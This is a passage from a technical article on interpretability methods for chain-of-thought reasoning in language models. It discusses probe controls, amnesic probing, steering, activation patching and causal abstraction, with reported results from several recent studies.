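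The paper also reports two failed attempts that came before this counterexample. One, on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, failed a check with shuffled labels. In the other, Llama-3.1-8B tended to list the options from A to D and then state its conclusion without a letter, so the next letter mostly reflected alphabetical order. The team fixed the rules for Qwen3-8B before collecting that model's data, but because of the earlier failures, the Qwen3-8B experiment wasn't an independent test of the whole idea.

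An earlier replication attempt, also on the 7-billion-parameter R1 model, had a similar problem. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, a probe on a window of 64 tokens predicted the final letter with 0.294 accuracy, barely above the 0.267 from always choosing the most common letter. Before the model mentioned another option, probe accuracy was 0.794 for the next mention and 0.303 for the final answer. But a probe trained on shuffled next-mention labels scored 0.426, well above the null of one third, because the model often discusses the options in order. Using 0.426 as the null still leaves a gap of 0.33, but the team doesn't count this as a replication because the control failed.

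### Why the results differ

The two settings differ in model, task, positions and type of probe, so any of these could explain the reversal. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by testing Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both DecisionDepth and MMLU, with the same attention probes. On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next mention didn't train reliably, so they computed no accuracies for either model on that task. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 probes reduced their training loss in a preliminary check. For Qwen3-8B, one probe at each layer ended with a higher loss than it started with.

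The smaller probe shows that the next mention is easy to decode on DecisionDepth, at least for Qwen3.5-4B with thinking mode off. A paper that reported only the failed probes' accuracy might have concluded that it is hard to decode.

On MMLU, the final answer also dominated for Qwen3.5-4B, with a difference of −0.356 at layer 19. On the 415 questions that both models shared, the difference between the models was only −0.008, with an interval from −0.069 to 0.052. Qwen3.5-4B therefore shows opposite patterns on DecisionDepth and MMLU, so the choice of model alone is unlikely to explain the contrast. This comparison is only suggestive, though. The analysis was exploratory, its rules were set after a training check had failed, and one of the three final-answer probes didn't train properly at layer 27.

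The task seems a plausible cause, because DecisionDepth requires the model to work through a chain of rules, and the model may not have an answer yet when it first names a candidate. That would fit the earlier contrast between the Parity task and multiple-choice questions, but confirming it would require a completed comparison.

The team's attempts to intervene don't show whether the next mention influences the final answer. They first shifted hidden states in the direction that most increased the probe's score for another candidate. Even when applied just before the final answer, where a working intervention should have changed the output, this shift changed none of 400 answers, so the team drew no conclusion from it.

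They then replaced the state before one candidate's name with the state from before another candidate's name in the same text. The model named the other candidate next in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. This is to be expected, since the replacement state came from just before that candidate's name. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without intervention. The model could still work out the final answer from the rest of the puzzle, so this small effect doesn't show that the answer was already settled or that the state had nothing to do with it.

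### Setting up the comparison

Han and colleagues recommend controls that are cheap compared with generating the chains of thought. For a probe that is supposed to read the running total in library problems, researchers could start by listing other labels that would give the same readings, and find places where they differ:

| Rival label | Where it differs from the running total |
|---|---|
| Next number to appear | Before the model writes "5 shelves", when the total is 135 |
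| Last number written | After "5 shelves" but before the division |
| Correct total | In solutions where the model has made a mistake |
| Typical total for the story | In new stories with totals from the same range |
| Step number | In solutions that reach similar totals after different numbers of steps |

Researchers should then fit the same kind of probe to each rival at the same positions, and confirm that each probe has learned its training task. If the running total is decodable only where it is also the next number, the probe provides no evidence of a stored total. If the total remains decodable before "5 shelves", the probe can't be reading the next number, but it may be reading the last one, since 135 has already appeared in the text. The most useful positions are those where the total differs from several rivals at once. If two probes' targets differ in how often they change or how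 many values they can take, the probes' raw accuracies aren't directly comparable.

Each label needs its own null, chosen before anyone looks at the results. Assuming that every answer is equally likely often sets the null too low, because models discuss options in order and some totals are more common than others. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can do from these patterns alone. The researchers should also decide how large an effect would matter and check that they have enough questions to detect it. With a null of 0.20 and a threshold of three standard errors, accuracy must exceed about 0.32 to be detectable with 100 questions, or 0.24 with 900.

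Before interpreting a low score, researchers should plant the running total in the hidden states at the positions they want to test, using several strengths and more than one form, such as along a line and around a circle. They should then repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer and training settings. If the probe misses a moderately strong planted signal, its failure to find a natural one is weak evidence about the model.

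## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Suppose a probe reads the running total in new library problems before the total appears in the text, and rival labels don't explain its success. The model may still reach its answer without using the part of the hidden state that the probe reads. To test this, researchers change the state and see whether the answer changes as the reading predicts.

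### Readable but idle

A model can hold the same quantity in two places. If two coordinates of a hidden state both equal the running total and later layers use only the first, a probe that reads the second will be perfectly accurate, yet changing that coordinate won't affect the answer.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a small transformer that computes six vectors in place of a written chain of thought. In the simplest task it receives three numbers and computes

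$$s_2 = x_1 x_2 + 1, \qquad s_3 = s_2 x_3 + 1,$$

keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 2, the intermediate value $s_2$ is 13 and the answer is 27. Linear probes could read $s_2$ from all six vectors. The team then gave the model a wrong $x_2$ and patched in states from the correct run, one position at a time. The best patch just before the first vector restored every answer. Patches at the first vector restored about 80% and those at the second about 70% in the earlier layers, but patches at later vectors restored none.

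The third and fourth vectors can supply the value, even though patching them had no effect. When the team let the answer position access only one source at a time, any of the first four vectors was enough to keep most of the accuracy. Patching a single late vector probably had no effect because the vectors are redundant, so the answer position still received the wrong value from the earlier ones.

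Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report a larger gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. Gemma 2 9B had to keep track of nested brackets. A probe read the nesting depth with 82.0% accuracy, although the model solved 0.0% of the problems. They conclude that the model encodes the right information but can't turn it into an answer. However, the probe used states from the ends of written steps, and those steps apparently state the depth already, since the team corrupts them by introducing depth errors.

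### Removing a direction

In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers remove whatever a linear probe can read and measure how the model's predictions change. They train a probe, scale its weights to a vector $\hat{w}$ of length 1, and subtract each state's component along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

Researchers then train a new probe on the edited states and repeat the process until linear probes can no longer read the running total. If the model uses the running total, it should do worse at the remaining arithmetic but about as well as before at everything else.

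Removing directions from a model's hidden states can hurt its performance regardless of what those directions encode, so the usual control removes the same number of random directions. But this may change the states too little for a fair comparison. In a space with 4,096 coordinates, a random direction accounts for 1/4,096 of a state's squared length on average, while a probe's direction may account for much more. A fairer control changes the states by the same distance as removing the probe's directions does, for example by removing the directions of a probe for an unrelated label.

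Accuracy can drop even if the model doesn't use the total, because the removed directions also carry anything that correlates with it, such as the size of the numbers in the problem. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model may still be using the total, either encoded in a form that linear probes can't read or recomputed from earlier tokens.

### Adding a direction

Researchers can also steer the model by adding a vector $v$ to its hidden states, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This allows a more specific prediction. If the model uses the total that the probe reads, steering that total from 135 to 140 should make the model continue with 140 ÷ 5 = 28. If it writes 140 but still ends with 27, the vector has probably only made the word "140" more likely.

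A useful first test is whether the probe's reading follows a change in the input. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calls a quantity strongly decodable if the probe still reads it correctly after such a change without being retrained. Steering then tests whether the model uses that quantity.

The control for steering is a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. Cox and colleagues used one when they flipped models' yes/no answers. If steering has no effect, it also needs to be tested where it ought to work. Han and colleagues' shift failed such a test, changing no answers even when applied just before the model gave one.

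A probe's weights can be a poor steering vector. Suppose one coordinate contains a signal plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The best linear probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so steering along its weights changes both coordinates, even though the classes differ only in the first. Mehrafarin and Konstas computed another vector from their probes that was almost the same as the difference between the two classes' average states. Its median cosine with the probe's weights was only 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen2.5 7B. If steering along a probe's weights fails, the difference between the averages is still worth trying.

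### Patching a state into a direct answer

Patching replaces the whole state, so it doesn't depend on finding the right direction. The natural control is to patch in a donor state from a different problem. If that works equally well, the content of the original donor state didn't matter.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used patching to look for solutions in chains of thought. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B twice on each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once asking for only the final number. In the number-only run, they replaced the last prompt token's hidden state with the state of one chain-of-thought token from the same layer, then let the model continue writing. They repeated this for every token in the chain and about half the layers. Patchscopes uses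 the same operation to get a description of the state.

Without a patch, Llama answered 84.6% of questions correctly with a chain of thought and 8.7% directly. Qwen answered 89.2% and 19.8% correctly. At least one patch produced the correct answer on 99.5% of questions for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen, including nearly all those on which the chain of thought had failed.

These figures are less impressive given the number of attempts. With about 170 tokens in a chain and 16 layers, there are roughly 2,700 patches per question. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 99.6% of questions. The success rate of individual patches is more informative, and it averaged between 20% and 34%, depending on the model and layer depth.

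As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions on Llama and replaced each state with a random vector of the same length. The model still answered correctly in 20.7% of these cases, so the content of the state matters for most successes. But that is about 135 successes per question on average, so the model might also answer many questions correctly at least once with random vectors.

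The patch could work by overriding the instruction to answer immediately. Llama's success rate depended strongly on what it wrote after the patch:

| Output after the patch | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full chain of thought | 62.5% |
| Equations only | 51.8% |
| Abbreviated reasoning | 36.6% |
| Final answer only | 10.8% |

When the model still answered directly, it was right about as often as without a patch (10.8% against 8.7%). States from verbs worked more often than states from the numbers in a calculation (41.8% against 13.2%), and states from the first quarter of the chain more often than those from the last (33.6% against 22.0%). The opposite would be more likely if the patches carried partial results. A verb's state may just get the model to continue a sentence of reasoning and then solve the problem in writing.

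Some evidence suggests that late states contain the answer. With patches from the last quarter, outputs that gave only a final answer were correct 15.3% of the time, compared with 8% to 9% with earlier patches. Patching verb states from other questions would show how much of the remaining effect comes from the switch to step-by-step writing. The random vectors don't test this, because they aren't states from a chain of thought.

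### When the label is the result of a patch

The probes in the follow-up by Mehrafarin and Konstas, described earlier, are trained to predict whether the direct run gives the correct answer after a patch. Averaged over 25 tasks, it did so for 17% of states on Llama and 28% on Qwen.

Such a label describes what a state can do, which no annotator could determine from the text. But it depends on the run that receives the patch, the layer, and the answer key. A state may rescue a direct answer without having influenced the original chain. The probe's reading is also only correlated with success. Verb states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting verbs, even if something else in those states causes the success. To test that, researchers would have to change the property the probe reads and patch in the edited state.

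Mehrafarin and Konstas took a step in this direction. For each question, they averaged the states whose patches had succeeded, $c^+$, and those whose patches had failed, $c^-$, and computed

$$d = c^+ - 0.5\,c^-.$$

They then rotated the last state of the direct prompt to point along $d$, without changing its length, and let the model write. Average accuracy over the 25 tasks was:

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
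|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Rotated towards the question's own $d$ | 85% | 86% |
| Rotated towards the question's own $c^-$ | 9% | 16% |
| Rotated towards the task's average $d$ | 46% | 50% |

With their own directions, the models wrote about 19 tokens per question, around a tenth as many as in a chain of thought. The low scores for $c^-$, which comes from the same chain and layer, show that rotating towards an arbitrary state from the chain isn't enough.

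However, the answer key determines which states go into which average. On true/false questions, a patch counts as successful if the model then writes the correct one of two words, so the average over successful patches may encode little more than "True" or "False". Llama scored 100% on Boolean expressions with its own directions, using three tokens per question, and 7% with the failed averages. A good control would build the directions the same way but with a wrong answer as the key. If the model then gave that wrong answer about as often as it had given the correct one, the directions would reflect the key rather than a solution the model had found.

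On arithmetic, a few tokens from the answer key can't explain the whole effect, because the model often wrote out short calculations. But part of the effect is common to all questions. The average direction for GSM8K raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 32%, and the one for multi-step arithmetic raised it from 0% to 48%, as we would expect if these directions make the model more likely to write out its calculations.

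Mehrafarin and Konstas say the directions could help train models to reason with fewer tokens. Their first attempt to predict a question's direction from its direct prompt left accuracy unchanged, so finding a direction still requires a full chain of thought, many patches and the correct answer.

### An error signal that didn't correct errors

A probe can predict failure accurately without giving researchers a way to prevent it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B's finished solutions predicted whether they were wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.95. The paper tested four ways of using this signal and concluded that it is diagnostic rather than causal.

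Two of these methods don't change any hidden states. Choosing the solution with the lowest error score from 12 attempts gave 62% accuracy on the 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. Asking the model to try again lowered accuracy by 3 points. These results show that the signal had limited practical use, but not whether it influences the answer.

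The steering experiment used

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w},$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the probe's error direction. At $\alpha = 1$ this is the same removal as in amnesic probing. At $\alpha = 8$ it multiplies the component by −7, so a state that pointed away from "error" now points strongly towards it. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 points. The main text reports no comparison with random directions, and a formula that pushes some states the wrong way isn't a good test of whether pushing them the right way would help.

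The team tested patching on problems that a model solved only some of the time. Replacing states in a new attempt with states from a correct one reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%. On the 7B model, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion. But all the 7B figures match multiples of 1/15, so the gain may be only two answers out of fifteen.

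The paper shows that none of these methods reliably turned the signal into better answers. To claim that the signal has no influence, researchers would need to show that adding the error direction to correct solutions does no more harm than adding random vectors.

### Readable before steerable

Training checkpoints can show whether the abilities to read a quantity and to steer with it develop together. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed Pythia models through pretraining. They probed for bindings, such as which of several candidates the prompt has paired with an item, and steered the model towards the candidate the probe picked. Probe accuracy rose during training. Across all trials, steering had almost no benefit at first, but a larger benefit later at two model sizes.

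At early checkpoints, the model seems to contain the information but not yet use it, though the steering failures there may come partly from the probe picking the wrong candidate. When Ravulapalli and Chadha supplied the correct candidate themselves, steering repaired many errors even at these checkpoints. They caution that their saved data can't separate the effect of the target's quality from that of the model's sensitivity to steering.

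*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found a related delay in the model Crystal, which could express anger before researchers could steer it towards anger with a linear direction. But expressing an emotion when asked is different from containing a signal that a probe can read, so the two delays may have different causes.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that even in a fully trained model, steering can fail to repair errors that a probe detects on medical questions. Accuracy without steering varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs, which makes small effects hard to measure, so the study compared each steered run with its own baseline.

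### When one wrong step changes the answer

Researchers can also intervene on the written chain, which tests whether the model uses the text rather than a particular hidden state. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The final answer was then wrong in the following shares of cases:

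| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's own accuracy falls from 86.5% on GSM8K to 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, so Jia and Mu argue that the chain becomes more important as problems get harder for the model. The type of error also differed between datasets, but a matched test supports their argument, since changing a number led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic and 3.9% of the time on GSM8K. Within MMLU, where the format is always the same, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

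They attribute 98.8% of the deviance their regression explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the type of error. But their four difficulty levels are datasets or parts of one, so the 98.8% also includes the effects of any other differences between the datasets. The BIG-Bench Hard rate may also be too high. In a random sample, human annotators found that the error had carried through in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the paper's labels.

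A model can depend on writing out its reasoning and still recover from an error, because the question and the earlier steps remain in its context. On GSM8K, one wrong step led Llama to a wrong answer only 12.4% of the time. But in the experiments of Mehrafarin and colleagues, the same model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 8.7% when it had to answer without a chain, so calling the chain "decorative" on easy problems goes too far.

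The effect also varies between models on the same task. Ye and colleagues corrupted a step in logic problems, removed the later steps and measured how far the correct answer's score exceeded the best alternative's. On average, this margin shrank by 84% for Llama but grew by 52% for Gemma, which solved 99% of the problems. These changes reflect both the error and the missing steps, so part of Gemma's gain may come from having less text to process.

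Hidden states can partly predict how a model will respond to an error. Jia and Mu's best probe was 86.2% accurate on Gemma at identifying the cases where the error led to a wrong answer. Steering along one probe direction didn't change how the model responded, and neither did steering along four random directions. Steering along eight directions at once, at the strongest setting, changed the model's behaviour in 14 of 57 continuations that had followed the error (interval 15% to 37%). The lack of effect from steering along one direction therefore doesn't rule out influence through several.

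### States the model never produces

An intervention can succeed or fail because the edited state is unlike anything the model normally computes. Sun and colleagues, for example, found a model that encodes digits around a circle. An edit that averages the states for two opposite digits would put the state at the centre, which represents no digit.

The patching results in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* may partly reflect this problem. Fully replacing the 3B model's states with those from a correct solution gave 35% accuracy, but blending the two in equal parts gave 0%. A lack of useful information in the correct solution's states should not, by itself, have made the blend so much worse than full replacement. Repeated edits can also do damage. Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated the state once in their main experiment. When they applied the full rotation at every generated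 token, accuracy fell to 6% for both models.

Using donors from nearly identical prompts, such as the library problem with 25 loans instead of 30, reduces the risk. Researchers can also check that the edited state's length and its distance from typical states are normal, and that the model still writes fluently. These checks can't guarantee that later layers process the state in the usual way, because a state can be normal on its own but inconsistent with the states of the surrounding tokens.

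### Maps that make any explanation fit

In causal abstraction, researchers use interventions to test whether a model follows a whole algorithm, such as "keep a running total, then divide". They look for an invertible map $\varphi$ that turns a hidden state into new coordinates, and assign some of these to the total. They replace those coordinates with the ones from another problem and convert the result back with $\varphi^{-1}$. The intervention succeeds if the model then outputs what the algorithm would give with the other problem's total.

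In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map $\varphi$ can be arbitrarily complex, researchers can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different hidden states. A flexible enough map can then perform the computation that researchers would attribute to the network. It can recognise each input from its state, put whatever value the algorithm requires into the chosen coordinates, and convert any combination of swapped values into a state that gives the required output.

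Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. They used sentences in which a model has to supply the name of the person who receives something. With nonlinear maps, they reached 100% success on language models with random weights and found good matches for the smallest trained Pythia models, although none of these models can do the task.

Linear maps avoid this problem, but they assume that the model encodes its variables linearly, and there is some evidence that models don't always do so. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how much complexity to allow. But they found that the maps needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, which suggests a useful comparison. Researchers could fit maps of several sizes to both the trained model and a copy with random weights, then test the maps on problems they weren't trained on. A simple map that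 works only on the trained model would be much better evidence that the model implements the algorithm than a large map with a perfect score.
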